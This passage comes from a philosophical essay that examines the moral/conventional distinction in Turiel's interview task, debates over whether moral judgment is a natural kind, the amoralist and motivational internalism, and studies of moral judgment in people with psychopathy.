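Even so, these are strong reasons to reject Turiel's claim that moral judgments are always about harm, justice or rights. They are weaker reasons to reject his interview. Someone who says that defecating in a temple is wrong, whoever allows it and wherever the temple is, seems to be condemning it morally. If so, the interview classifies the judgment correctly, while Turiel's definition of morality wrongly excludes it. To show that the answer pattern is not sufficient for moral judgment, a critic would have to find people who give the same answers about something that is plainly not a moral matter.

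Prudential rules are better examples than taboos. Sackris observes that parents teach "Do not touch the electrical outlet" as an absolute rule that applies wherever the child goes. A child who has learned it could sensibly say that touching a live socket would not be OK at any school, even if all the teachers allowed it. She would be right, but she would not be making a moral judgment. So the answers about permission and generality can at best separate moral judgments from conventional ones. To rule out prudential judgments, an interviewer would have to ask the child for her reasons.

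Another weakness of the question about other places, as Katinka Quintelier and Daniel Fessler point out, is that people may expect almost every society to have a convention against certain acts. A boy who says that hitting would be wrong at another school may be assuming that the other school forbids it. The question about permission is better in this respect, because he has to imagine that the rule is gone.

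### Whipping, spanking and slavery

Nearly all the harmful acts in the early studies were ones children would know, such as hair-pulling. Researchers kept to these acts even with adults, and Blair used them with imprisoned men who had killed. Kelly and Stich suspected that people would answer differently about adult wrongs. The philosopher Bernard Williams had suggested that people do not extend all their moral judgments to societies remote from their own. Some Americans at the time also seemed to think that the authorities could make harsh treatment of the detainees at Guantanamo Bay acceptable.

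With Kevin Haley, Serena Eng and Fessler, they put pairs of stories on the web. In one pair, an officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. The first story is set on a cargo ship three hundred years ago, when whipping was a common and lawful punishment and almost everyone approved of it. The second is set on a large American cargo ship in 2004. Across both reading orders, 51% of participants said the whipping three hundred years ago was OK, and 10% said the whipping in 2004 was OK. At least 41% therefore condemned the modern whipping and accepted the old one.

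Another pair was about Ms Williams, a third-grade teacher who spanks a disruptive boy for repeatedly hitting other children. When spanking was against the law and her principal had told her not to do it, 5% of participants said it was OK. When the law and the principal allowed it, 44% did. The researchers tested the effect of authority in five more scenarios, and in each one it changed a significant number of participants' answers. Significantly fewer participants judged slavery wrong in ancient Greece and Rome than in the American South.

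The answers about spanking are weaker evidence than they seem. In the first story, the teacher breaks the law and disobeys her principal. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking in itself could condemn her for that and then approve once she had permission, which is how a child answers about pajamas. This person would have made a conventional judgment and given the conventional pattern of answers, as Turiel would predict. A real counterexample would be someone who thought it morally wrong to spank the boy and changed their mind only because the principal allowed it. The percentages don't show how many such people there were.

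The whipping stories don't have this problem, but they change more than the date. Turiel himself required moral judgments to apply to everyone in similar circumstances. A participant might think that an officer three centuries ago had fewer other means of keeping a crew sober on watch, or that a sailor who joined such a ship knew the penalties. She could then hold a general view about when whipping is wrong and still answer differently about the two officers. The word "OK" is also a problem, because the web study, unlike the 2021 experiment on question framing, did not tell participants whether to give their own opinion or to answer as if they lived at the time of the story.

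The answers about slavery are harder to explain by a difference in circumstances. Some participants may have meant to excuse slaveholders who grew up where almost everyone accepted slavery, while agreeing that what they did was wrong. But we can't safely assume that all of them meant this. If even a few thought slavery in Athens was permissible and also judged slavery in Mississippi morally wrong, then a person can make a moral judgment without generalizing it to every time and place.

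In 2015, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, including Stich, extended the inquiry to seven societies. The acts in this study and the earlier one included stealing, wife beating and rape as well as whipping and slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the departures from Turiel's pattern in both studies as fairly dramatic, and reports that people in the seven societies judged harmful acts less bad when they had happened long ago or far away. The last finding is evidence against versions of the task in which people are asked how serious an act is. It is weaker evidence against Turiel's version, because someone can think a beating in a distant country is less bad than one next door and still think it wrong.

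Paulo Sousa and Jared Piazza have been the most persistent critics of these two studies. They defend a revised version of Turiel's view, on which people give the moral pattern when they see an injustice, not just harm. An officer who whips a sailor hurts him, but a participant may think he deserved the lashes. Fessler and colleagues replied in 2016 that Piazza and Sousa had misunderstood them. Alejandro Rosas had already argued in 2012 that opponents of the moral/conventional distinction were making avoidable mistakes.

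Sousa and Piazza's proposal is plausible for spanking and whipping, where people disagree about what the victim deserves. But it would be empty if the only evidence that someone saw an injustice in ancient slavery were that she condemned it. Researchers would have to ask about injustice separately, as Royzman and colleagues asked about harm to the guests. Even if the proposal is right, it concerns which acts people condemn in the moral way, so it doesn't show that a judgment that varies with time or authority isn't a moral one.

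### Imagining that the rules were different

Another study, by Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, suggests a different reason for unexpected answers. Wearing pajamas to the office can upset colleagues, and so in a sense harm them, but only because they have a custom against it. Torturing a puppy would hurt the puppy whatever anyone thought. To notice the difference, a person has to imagine that everyone accepts the act and then work out whether it would still do harm.

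In 2014 the three researchers gave American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. People with low scores were more likely to say that an act such as wearing pajamas to work would not be OK even in a culture where everyone had agreed that it was. This may be because they kept picturing shocked colleagues, even though the question had told them to imagine otherwise, and not because they held stricter moral views.

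If this is right, the task partly measures how well people reason about imaginary situations, and some people will seem to moralize conventions when they have only failed to follow the question. The same could be true of the four-year-olds who told Yucel and colleagues that wearing pajamas to school would not be okay even with the teacher's permission. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin also suggested that limited reasoning, not different values, explained why Haidt's poorer participants condemned so many harmless acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia rightly treats this suggestion with suspicion. The three researchers could have tested it by comparing richer and poorer people, but did not.

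A defender of the task can't blame every awkward result on poor reasoning. The low scorers mistakenly gave the same answer after the imagined change as before it, but the people who excused whipping when it was set three hundred years ago changed their verdict with the setting. A failure to imagine that things were different therefore doesn't explain their answers.

### Moral judgment as a natural kind

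The task's answer pattern might still mark out moral judgments, despite many exceptions, if moral judgment is a natural kind, a category whose members share properties for an underlying reason. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that scientists discover what defines such kinds. Nobody found out that water is H2O, for example, by analysing the word "water". Later philosophers developed his work into an account in which scientists start with obvious samples, look for properties that most of the samples have and most other things lack, and infer that a law of nature connects these properties.

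Turiel's research can be described in the same way. He began with judgments that were obviously moral, such as those about hitting, and others that were obviously conventional, and found that people's answers about permission and generality separated the two. On this description, it would not matter that he had taken both conditions from philosophers who disputed them, because he would have evidence for them that the philosophers lacked. Kelly and his co-authors first sketched this defence in 2007, although their own results made them doubt it.

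Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, develops it much further. A natural kind has to play a part in scientific explanations, and he argues that moral judgment does, since it explains how people cooperate, punish, and reason about subjects outside morality. On his account, judging an act such as cheating morally wrong differs from judging it imprudent because the person thinks of its wrongness as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. The standard interview covers the first three features. For objectivity, he relies on separate experiments in which researchers asked participants, for example, whether two people who disagree about cheating could both be right.

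Harm does not appear on Kumar's list, although people usually mention it when they explain their moral judgments. He points out that someone can believe morality is based on God's will, or on the nature of rational agency, and still have a view about morality. So the Hindus who condemned the widow's diet and the students who condemned incest on religious grounds are not counterexamples to his account. They judged a different range of acts morally wrong. For the same reason, he rejects Nicholas Southwood's proposal that moral and conventional judgments differ in their grounds.

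Kumar also replies to the case of the electrical socket that the concept of morality that interests him is a social one, about how to get along with other people. He thinks that a person has prudential but not moral reasons to feed himself. This rules out the child who avoids the socket for her own sake. But it makes the four features sufficient only for judgments about how people treat one another, and perhaps not for all of those. For example, "Never lend a stranger your savings" concerns other people, and a cautious man may think it serious advice, sound everywhere, independent of anyone's authority and objectively correct, without thinking that lending the money would be immoral.

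The features don't always have to occur together. Following the philosopher Richard Boyd, Kumar describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that support one another, typically because some mechanism keeps them together. Mammals, for example, typically have fur, produce milk and give birth to live young. The platypus lays eggs, but it is still a mammal, and mammals are still a natural kind. So Kumar can accept that some people judge whipping morally wrong but don't condemn it in every century. He also notes that in many of the web study's scenarios, participants did judge that authority made no difference.

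Seriousness is probably the weakest member of Kumar's cluster. Stich reports that participants in studies by Turiel and his colleagues rated wearing pajamas to school as worse than stealing a pencil. Objectivity is doubtful too, since Sackris and James Beebe found in a survey that people treat moral claims as much less objective when they think the claims are controversial. Kumar can call these exceptions as well, but the reply becomes less convincing each time he uses it. Zoologists can explain why the platypus has fur and milk although it lays eggs. But Kumar's mechanism keeps moral beliefs consistent with moral emotions, and it isn't obvious why that would lead someone who thinks an act is wrong even if permitted to think it was also wrong in ancient Rome.

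A cluster allows for judgments that are partly moral. In a later paper on psychopathy, Kumar calls these "proto moral judgments" and contrasts them with "full-fledged" ones. A person who makes them has only a partial grasp of moral concepts. The category would also be useful for children. Some of the preschoolers whom Smetana and colleagues interviewed said that permission would make hitting or teasing OK. A child who thinks hitting is seriously wrong, and wrong at every school, but OK if the teachers permit it, would not have to be put in either of Turiel's classes. But if almost any strong disapproval has one or two of the features, then almost any counts as a proto moral judgment, and saying that a child makes them conveys very little.

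If Kumar is right, no single answer in the interview is necessary for moral judgment. It is less clear whether the complete pattern is sufficient, because the visible marks of a kind can occur without whatever normally produces them. Iron pyrites, for example, is yellow and shiny, and people have mistaken it for gold. Someone who had memorized the expected answers would give the complete pattern without thinking of wrongness in any of the four ways. Kumar also holds that a moral judgment combines a moral belief with a moral emotion, and the interview doesn't test for emotion. So his theory supports treating the pattern as a sign of moral judgment, but not as sufficient for it.

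### Why the features might not cluster

Kelly and Stich prefer a theory that Stich developed with Chandra Sripada, on which the features don't especially tend to occur together. On this theory, people have an innate mechanism for picking up the norms of their community. Once a person has absorbed a norm, she wants to follow it for its own sake and to punish those who break it, so she will tend to say that breaking it is wrong even if the authorities permit it. But the norm can be about anything, from violence to burial, and it may apply to everyone or only to unmarried men. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that people who say permission makes no difference will also say that the rule holds everywhere.

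Some people do separate the two answers. Nichols's college students thought that disgusting table manners were wrong even if the hosts permitted them, but not that the rule held elsewhere. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said the same about several religious rules. On Stich and Sripada's theory these are ordinary norms of limited scope, whereas Turiel has to call them a mixture and Kumar exceptions.

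The theory doesn't explain why so many children, in so many countries, give the moral answers together about hitting and the conventional ones together about clothes. That would be surprising if people could combine the answers in almost any way. Kelly and Stich can fairly say that researchers chose acts that would produce this result. In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Stich and Edouard Machery list some of the acts that most studies have left out: apostasy, blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead, marrying a cousin, and failing to circumcise one's sons. They call the success of the natural-kind defence an open question. Stich also worked on both of the main studies that count against that defence, so it would be good if researchers with no stake in the dispute asked the same participants about a hundred such acts and measured how often the answers about permission predict the answers about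 other places.

If the features don't cluster, a researcher who finds that a girl would condemn an act even if it were permitted cannot infer that she would condemn it elsewhere, or that she has a special moral way of thinking. Kelly and Stich conclude that the ability to pass Turiel's task is not a measure of moral cognition or of anything else of psychological interest. They still accept that common sense distinguishes moral rules from conventional ones, although they say the two sets probably overlap. For example, a man who wears a clown suit to his father's funeral breaks a convention and also does something morally wrong.

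### The case for abandoning the distinction

Sackris goes further and recommends that philosophers stop treating moral judgment as a distinctive kind of judgment. He and Rasmus Larsen have argued elsewhere that nothing unifies moral judgments as a class. His main argument here is that if people drew a meaningful distinction between moral and conventional violations, moral judgments should differ from others in the brain activity that accompanies them. But neuroscientists who study moral judgment report that it relies on general processes. Liane Young and James Dungan wrote in 2012 that "morality is virtually everywhere in the brain". Sackris knows of only one imaging study that compared judgments about moral and conventional violations. In that 2017 study, White and colleagues found that the two kinds of judgment largely involve the same brain areas.

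The first step of this argument is doubtful. People presumably use the same general abilities to think about chess and bridge, but they don't confuse the rules of the two games. Likewise, a judgment that hitting is morally wrong could differ in content from a judgment that it is against the rules, even if the same parts of the brain are active. The evidence counts against Turiel's claim that children develop separate cognitive processes for morality and convention, but much less against Kumar, whose four features belong to the content of a moral judgment.

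Sackris also borrows an argument from Joyce, who believes that the distinction is innate. Joyce asks how children could learn it. They can see that adults take some misdeeds more seriously than others, but they can't tell from what they see which rules an authority could change. Sackris accepts the argument but concludes that people don't consistently make the distinction. Yet children may have more evidence than Joyce allows. In the preschools that Nucci and Turiel visited, victims often cried or protested when another child wronged them, but hardly any child responded to a breach of convention. A child who has been hit can work out that the blow would have hurt just as much if the teacher had allowed it.

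The surveys support Sackris better than the brain scans do. Besides the web study on whipping, he cites a follow-up by Quintelier and Fessler that confirmed its findings, his own survey with Beebe, and the experiment on question framing. He thinks context affects how people treat a rule more than content does. Parents present the rule about sockets to a toddler as absolute, but by adolescence rules about homework and drunk driving have replaced it. He would prefer researchers to study "normative judgments" in general, including judgments about what to eat or wear, and find out whether the moral ones differ before building theories about them. This is sensible advice. When Paul Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how stable moral judgments are over time, they did not compare them with judgments about careers or romantic partners, so nobody could tell whether the instability had anything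 to do with morality.

Sackris holds that moral judgment has no boundary for psychologists to find, so their search for sufficient conditions could at most reveal what makes a judgment normative. But a word can mark a real difference without naming a natural kind. Botanists have no theory of weeds, since a weed is only a plant growing where someone doesn't want it, but a gardener can still be right or wrong about whether a plant is a weed. Similarly, the girl at the preschool either thought that the hitting was wrong apart from any rule or thought only that the teachers had forbidden it. If "moral judgment" is a term like "weed", experiments on clustering will not reveal its sufficient conditions, and philosophers will have to find them by asking what people mean when they call an act wrong.

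## Competence with moral words

We usually find out what someone means by a word by watching how she uses it. A toddler who calls cats and sheep "dog" doesn't yet mean what her parents mean. Suppose a man diagnosed with psychopathy says that hitting someone was wrong, and always uses "wrong" just as his neighbours do. It would be natural to conclude that he thinks the hitting was wrong, whatever he feels about it, though perhaps a person could learn to use the word perfectly and still be talking only about other people's opinions.

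### Application, inference and argument

Competence with moral words is the ability to apply them to the right cases, draw the right inferences from them, and use them properly in argument.

A speaker shows the first ability when she says that it was wrong to take an old man's wallet but not wrong to pick it up and hand it back, and can classify acts nobody has discussed with her. To apply the word to "the right cases," she needs only to agree with other speakers often enough for them to recognize what she is talking about. She can do that even if some of the acts she calls wrong are not really wrong. A slaveholder who thinks it wrong to help a runaway is mistaken about that act, but he is still competent with the word.

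Someone can apply moral words correctly without making moral judgments. An anthropologist who has lived on an island for years may sort acts into taboo and permitted more accurately than many islanders, without thinking that any of the taboo acts are wrong. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, gives the similar example of an atheist who thinks, perhaps correctly, that he interprets Scripture better than believers do.

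A speaker can infer from "It is wrong to read her letters" that "It is wrong to pay somebody else to read them". The anthropologist can do this too, once she knows how the islanders' rules work, just as a historian of Roman law can work out who owned a slave's child without believing that anyone can rightfully own a person. A few inferences are more revealing. Someone who uses "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong" has to infer from "nobody objects to it" that it isn't wrong, while other speakers can refuse to.

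A speaker who is competent with moral words can commend a neighbour for returning a lost wallet, object when a friend plans to keep one he has found, and disagree when he says that the owner is too rich to mind. She would also withdraw her objection if she learned that the wallet was his own. A student in a debating competition can do all this for a position she thinks absurd, so moral judgment must require at least sincerity as well. Even a sincere speaker may have only part of this ability. To disagree and retract, she only has to treat wrongness as a question with better and worse answers, but to commend or object, she apparently has to be for or against something. C. L. Stevenson, whom Johnson (2001) quotes, required an account of "good" to provide for both parts, by making goodness open to intelligent disagreement and also "magnetic". Someone who could argue about goodness but felt no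 pull towards it would meet only the first requirement.

### Brink's amoralist and Hare's reply

In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink described the amoralist, who regards certain demands as moral and not just conventional, yet remains unmoved by them. Brink thought that such a person could still make moral judgments. If she is possible, then a sincere speaker can make moral judgments by using the words competently, whether or not she cares. Motivational externalists hold this position. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it, however weak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains.

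Many people who seem to fit Brink's description don't. Lenman points out that someone who thinks swearing is wrong might go on swearing but raise his children not to, or vote for a party that wants to stop it. His judgment moves him to do something, so he is at most a partial amoralist. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick, which Bromwich discusses at length in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, is closer to Brink's description. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger without any apparent risk. A woman called Virginia tells him that helping is his moral obligation and a matter of fighting enormous injustice. He readily agrees, but says he doesn't care to concern himself with such things, and later he shows no regret.

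In 1952, R. M. Hare had already suggested that people like Patrick use moral words in inverted commas. On this view, when Patrick agrees that he has an obligation, he means only that people like Virginia would call it one. He can sincerely make this claim about Virginia's society while having no moral opinion of his own. If Hare is right, a speaker could pass many tests of competence by reporting other people's standards.

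Brink complained that the inverted-commas reading does not take seriously the amoralist, who is supposed to mean what she says. Lenman replies that such a person is conceivable only if externalism is true, which is the point in dispute. But Hare also assumes the point in dispute if his only reason for thinking that Patrick uses moral words in an inverted-commas sense is that Patrick is unmoved.

Svavarsdóttir argued that the burden of proof is on the internalist, who excludes a reasonable explanation of Patrick's conduct before looking at the evidence. Bromwich replies with the case of Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees with Virginia and then helps. Here, Bromwich says, the externalist excludes an explanation, namely that a sincere moral judgment necessarily moved her. The cases are not quite parallel, since an externalist can accept that Patricia helped because she thought she ought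 to. He denies only that the judgment had to move her, and her helping doesn't show whether it had to. It seems fairer to leave both explanations of Patrick open and find out how else he uses the word.

### "Wrong" and "called wrong"

Suppose Patrick also says, "Everyone here thinks it is fine to turn refugees back at the border, and everyone is mistaken. It's wrong." If by "wrong" he meant "what people here call wrong", he would be contradicting himself. So the ability to say that everyone is mistaken is some evidence that a speaker isn't using the word in inverted commas.

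Lenman answers that Patrick may think his neighbours have failed to notice that their own principles condemn turning refugees back. He would then be interpreting their code, as the atheist interprets the Bible, and could think he does it better than they do. A more demanding test is whether he can reject the principles themselves. Lenman thinks an unmoved speaker who did this on a large scale would become unintelligible. People can make sense of a man who sincerely believes that the gods are malevolent tadpoles, but not of one who offers this as an interpretation of St Paul. Similarly, they can make sense of very strange moral views only in someone who lives by them.

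He is probably right about the extreme cases, a quibble about a code and talk of tadpoles, but many views lie between them. Imagine a merchant in 1700 who thinks slavery is wrong, although nearly everyone he knows accepts it on principle. His neighbours would understand him. If he added that he didn't care, and kept investing in slave ships, they might think him a scoundrel, but it is hard to believe they would stop understanding him.

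Turiel's question about permission does not always identify someone who uses "wrong" to mean "called wrong". Such a person should say that an act would be all right if everybody allowed it, unless he means "condemned by people here and now". Then he would apply today's standards to the imagined case and say that hitting would still be wrong even if all the teachers allowed it. It is better to ask whether people might be mistaken about what is wrong as things are, since that question leaves their actual standards in place.

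An interviewer can also notice what makes a speaker change his mind. If Patrick is reporting public opinion, a good survey showing that most people approve of turning refugees back should make him withdraw his claim. If he is judging the policy, the survey should matter much less to him than news that the refugees had been in no danger.

These tests rule out only one non-moral meaning. A speaker who used "wrong" to mean only "causes more misery than happiness" could pass them by saying that everybody was mistaken and ignoring every survey, but it isn't clear that she would be judging anything morally wrong. She might be like a doctor who says that a habit shortens life without saying whether anyone should give it up.

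Lenman argues more generally that the amoralist depends on other people. Not everyone could use "good" to mean "what my fellows consider good", because each person's meaning would then depend on what the others meant by "good", and so on without end. He imagines a planet called Amorality, where scientists in university morality departments record the moral facts and nobody lets the discoveries affect what they want or do. He thinks the story is preposterous, and that externalists cannot explain why without making the individual amoralist preposterous too.

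The regress shows that inverted-commas uses require somebody who uses the word without them, but not that everyone who is unmoved must be using inverted commas. Prices would not exist if nobody cared about money, but a hermit who cares nothing for it can still judge that a loaf costs two pounds, and not merely that other people call this its price. An externalist can say the same about wrongness. Perhaps a community has to care before it can have moral words, but not every member has to.

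### Smith's colour argument

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), found a way to resist Brink without supposing that the amoralist is reporting opinions. He imagined a woman, blind from birth, with a machine that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The woman applies colour words to the same things as sighted people, and the same properties of those things explain why she does.
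2. She isn't reporting what others call red, since she responds to the surfaces themselves and may be more accurate than sighted people are.
3. Even so, philosophers can reasonably dispute whether she has mastered colour words, because mastery may require the capacity for certain visual experiences.
4. So reliable application, guided by the right properties, doesn't settle whether a speaker has mastered a word.
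5. The amoralist is in a similar position. She applies moral words reliably, guided by the right properties, and philosophers dispute whether mastering them requires being motivated.
6. So her reliable use doesn't settle whether she has mastered moral words, or whether she makes moral judgments.

Smith held the stronger view that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail". The colour case can't establish this, and his separate argument for it is based on how people's motives change with their moral opinions.

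Externalists object that the analogy assumes what it should prove. Motivation is to "wrong" as sight is to "red" only if being moved is part of understanding "wrong", which they deny. This is a good objection to the stronger conclusion. It weakens step 6 much less, because step 6 is only the claim that the question is open, whereas Brink needed competent use to settle it.

They can also point out that in the colour case we can say what is missing without relying on a theory of mastery. The woman does not know what red looks like. If surgeons gave her sight and switched off the machine, she would have to learn which of her new experiences was of red. It is much less clear what Patrick would learn if he began to care about refugees. An internalist might say he would discover that an act's being wrong is a reason not to do it. But Patrick could reply that he already knew this, and that such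 reasons had never interested him.

Lenman's analogy has the same weakness. Scientists on a planet where nobody eats might study a chemical property that all delicious food happens to have, and never know that the food is yummy. They lack the experience of eating, which again one can identify without a theory of what "delicious" means.

The analogy also seems to work against internalists when a person loses a capacity she once had. A painter who goes blind at fifty still knows what "red" means. Bromwich describes Richard Joyce's character Eugenie, a well-brought-up girl with a particularly sensitive moral sense who is corrupted by libertines. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by the good and attracted to the wicked. If Eugenie is like the painter, she has kept her moral concepts. So even if nobody could learn what "wrong" means without caring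 about morality at some time, it would not follow that every judgment of wrongness motivates the person who makes it. The argument would then apply only to people who have never cared about morality.

Step 3 relies on a doubt about blind people that goes back to John Locke, and psychologists have tested it. In the 1970s Gloria Marmor asked blind college students how similar various colours were, and their answers came close to Isaac Newton's colour wheel. *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color* compares 20 blind and 20 sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to know the colours of objects such as bananas. But researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand as well as anyone that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (Medical Xpress, *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same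 way*, 2021).

These participants are almost the reverse of Smith's woman. They are worse than sighted people at applying colour words but about as good at some inferences, so a test of one ability would be a poor guide to the other. The results also make it harder to dismiss a blind person's talk of colour as parroting. They do not show that she has fully mastered "red", since both sides in the philosophical dispute already knew that she could learn a great deal about colour without seeing any.

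### Understanding a word imperfectly

Bromwich uses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge to argue for a conclusion like Smith's. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. Bromwich says that Albert doesn't understand the concept of a sofa, even though he applies the word correctly, because he denies what is essential to sofas. Someone could likewise apply "wrong" correctly without understanding the concept.

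Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, uses Burge's ideas to reach nearly the opposite result. On her view, people share concepts that they grasp to different degrees, and someone can think about penguins while having several false beliefs about what penguins are. She holds that a person who fully grasped a moral concept would be motivated by judgments involving it, but that a person can make such judgments with an incomplete grasp, so the amoralist is possible.

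Sawyer seems to have the stronger argument. Albert's theory is absurd because it is a theory about sofas. If he had no concept of a sofa, he could not have a mistaken belief about what sofas are for. Likewise, Patrick may understand wrongness poorly, perhaps because he doesn't see why it should matter to him, and still judge that turning refugees back is wrong. Anyone who says that Patrick makes no moral judgment needs to explain why the gap in his understanding is so much more serious than the gap in Albert's.

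Sawyer's main example is less convincing. She borrows Mark Greenberg's case of Alice, a libertarian philosopher who decides that fairness is only equality in disguise and is no reason for doing anything. Alice still judges correctly which procedures are fair, but these judgments no longer motivate her. Sawyer argues, plausibly, that Alice does not now use "fair" to mean "what others call fair", because she has changed her mind about the worth of fairness and not about what it is. But Alice has also stopped believing that it is wrong to be unfair, and she may have lost her motivation because she lost that moral judgment. The case would support the externalist only if Alice still thought unfairness was wrong and did not care, which would make it the same kind of case as Patrick's.

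### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose Patrick and Virginia apply "wrong" to the same acts, but only Virginia lets it guide her. Whether they share a concept depends on whether the concept is determined by what the word tracks or by what people do with it. A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons separates the two.

The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment adapts an earlier one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Putnam concluded that "water" means something else there. When a visitor from Earth says "This isn't water" and a local says "It is", they are not really disagreeing.

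*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains the moral version with a theory on which "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximizing happiness. The people of Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to praise acts and to decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use, such as conformity to certain strict duties. A doctor from Earth says it is right to lie to a dying man to spare him misery, and a doctor from Moral Twin Earth says it isn't. According to the theory, they could both be correct, and they would no more disagree than Putnam's visitor and the local do. But they do seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is false. *Moral Kombat* argues more generally that, whatever local facts are supposed to fix the meaning of moral words, someone can imagine two communities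 in which those facts differ.

Hare had used a similar argument forty years earlier, about a people who commend anyone who is bold and burly and collects more scalps than average. In *Disagreement and the Semantics* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell treat Hare's argument as a model for arguments from an impression of disagreement to a conclusion about meaning, though they reject its stereotype of native peoples.

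That move is open to question. In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson holds that people can genuinely disagree even when their words differ in meaning and reference. If one friend says "Let's go out" and another says "Let's stay in", they are in conflict without sharing a disputed term, and perhaps the two doctors are in conflict in the same way about what to do with the dying man. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids this difficulty by describing a single person who keeps her moral beliefs after recognizing that they don't match the facts that supposedly determine their content. Imagine a woman who learns from a psychologist that she has only ever called acts wrong when they were disloyal to her family. She could be horrified and conclude that she had often been mistaken about what is wrong, without having to accept that wrongness is disloyalty to her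 family.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defends a version of the tracking view against the original argument. In *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), he proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds, much as "water" refers to a natural kind. People's particular beliefs don't determine which acts belong to a moral kind, so people with very different moral views can be disagreeing about the same thing. If moral kinds exist, the two doctors can share a concept because of what their words refer to. But a defender of this view still has to explain what connects both communities to one kind when different properties regulate their speech. The obvious candidate is that both use the word to settle what to do.

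The role of moral words in guiding action probably matters to whether two communities share a concept. It helps explain why the Hindus of Bhubaneswar and the Americans of Chicago could disagree about whether a widow may eat fish, and were not just using words with different meanings. This gives Hare some support, but not against Brink, because everyone on Moral Twin Earth uses "right" to guide their actions, as nearly everyone on Earth does, so the thought experiment contains nobody like Patrick. He learned "wrong" from people who use it to guide their actions, and he may mean the same thing by it as they do.

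### Deferring to people who know better

People often take the meaning of a word from others. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on speakers who could tell them apart. Patrick might rely on Virginia for "wrong" in the same way. This would be different from using the word in inverted commas. Suppose a town mistakenly condemns left-handedness, and a man there says "Left-handedness is wrong". What he says is true if he means only that the town calls it wrong, but false if he is trying to speak of whatever property the townspeople have in mind.

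Deference can therefore let someone talk about wrongness, and not just about opinions. Whether it also gives him the concept depends on how much he has to defer about. A girl who hears from her grandmother that usury is wrong, and has no idea what usury is, may understand "wrong" perfectly well. If she knew nothing about wrongness except that her grandmother has a word for it, she could still repeat that usury is wrong, and even pass on a truth, but she would hardly be judging usury. To judge it, she would at least have to know that calling an act wrong counts against doing it.

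Sawyer adds that deference cannot ultimately settle how people ought to apply a concept, since experts also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. A learner can usually identify experts on elms by their training and check what they say against the trees. Learning "wrong" from others is harder because he has to decide whom to trust, and if he trusts Virginia because she seems a good woman, he is already making evaluations of his own. A small child avoids this problem by trusting whoever brings him up, and that may be how everyone begins. Whether an adult should accept a particular moral verdict on someone else's word is a separate question, because he can have the concept and still be unsure about the case.

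### What competent use can establish

A short list of correct verdicts shows very little, since the anthropologist could give a similar list about taboos. Extended argument is better evidence. If a speaker rejects principles that everyone around her accepts, and changes her mind because of facts about the act rather than facts about opinion, she is very probably not using "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense. If moral judgment requires only competence and sincerity, she makes moral judgments. If it also requires motivation, more conversation may not reveal whether she does, because Patrick can say almost anything that Virginia can.

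Skill with moral words is not necessary for moral judgment either. A man who loses most of his speech after a stroke may no longer be able to apply the word "wrong", reason with it or retract it. If he sees a nurse slap another patient, his silence does not show that he has no opinion about whether the slap was wrong.

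## What tests of people with psychopathy have found

Clinicians diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his records and scores him on 20 items, such as superficial charm, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Philosophers are interested in people with the diagnosis because many of them harm others without apparent guilt but still say that harming others is wrong, so they seem to be real examples of Brink's amoralist.

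Some people classed as having psychopathy may not be good examples of people who lack remorse or empathy. A rater scores each of the checklist's 20 items 0, 1 or 2, and American researchers usually count a total of 30 out of 40 as psychopathy. Someone could score 0 on five items, including lack of remorse and lack of empathy, and still reach 30. Some items also measure conduct rather than feelings. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) note in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* that the checklist covers juvenile delinquency and the variety of a person's crimes, and they think it may therefore exaggerate any link between psychopathy and poor moral judgment.

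### Blair's offenders

In 1995 James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without it. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, those with psychopathy were patients in psychiatric hospitals, legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder.

Blair's eight stories were about schoolchildren. Dolan and Fullam (2010) reused them and list them in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, takes another's bag or smashes the school piano. In the conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. Dolan and Fullam's interviewer asked whether the act was OK, how bad it was on a scale from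 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it. None of these questions is about other schools or countries, so this version measures only part of Turiel's pattern.

The offenders without psychopathy distinguished misdeeds like hitting from misdeeds like talking in class, but those with psychopathy generally did not. The offenders with psychopathy said that both kinds would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare.

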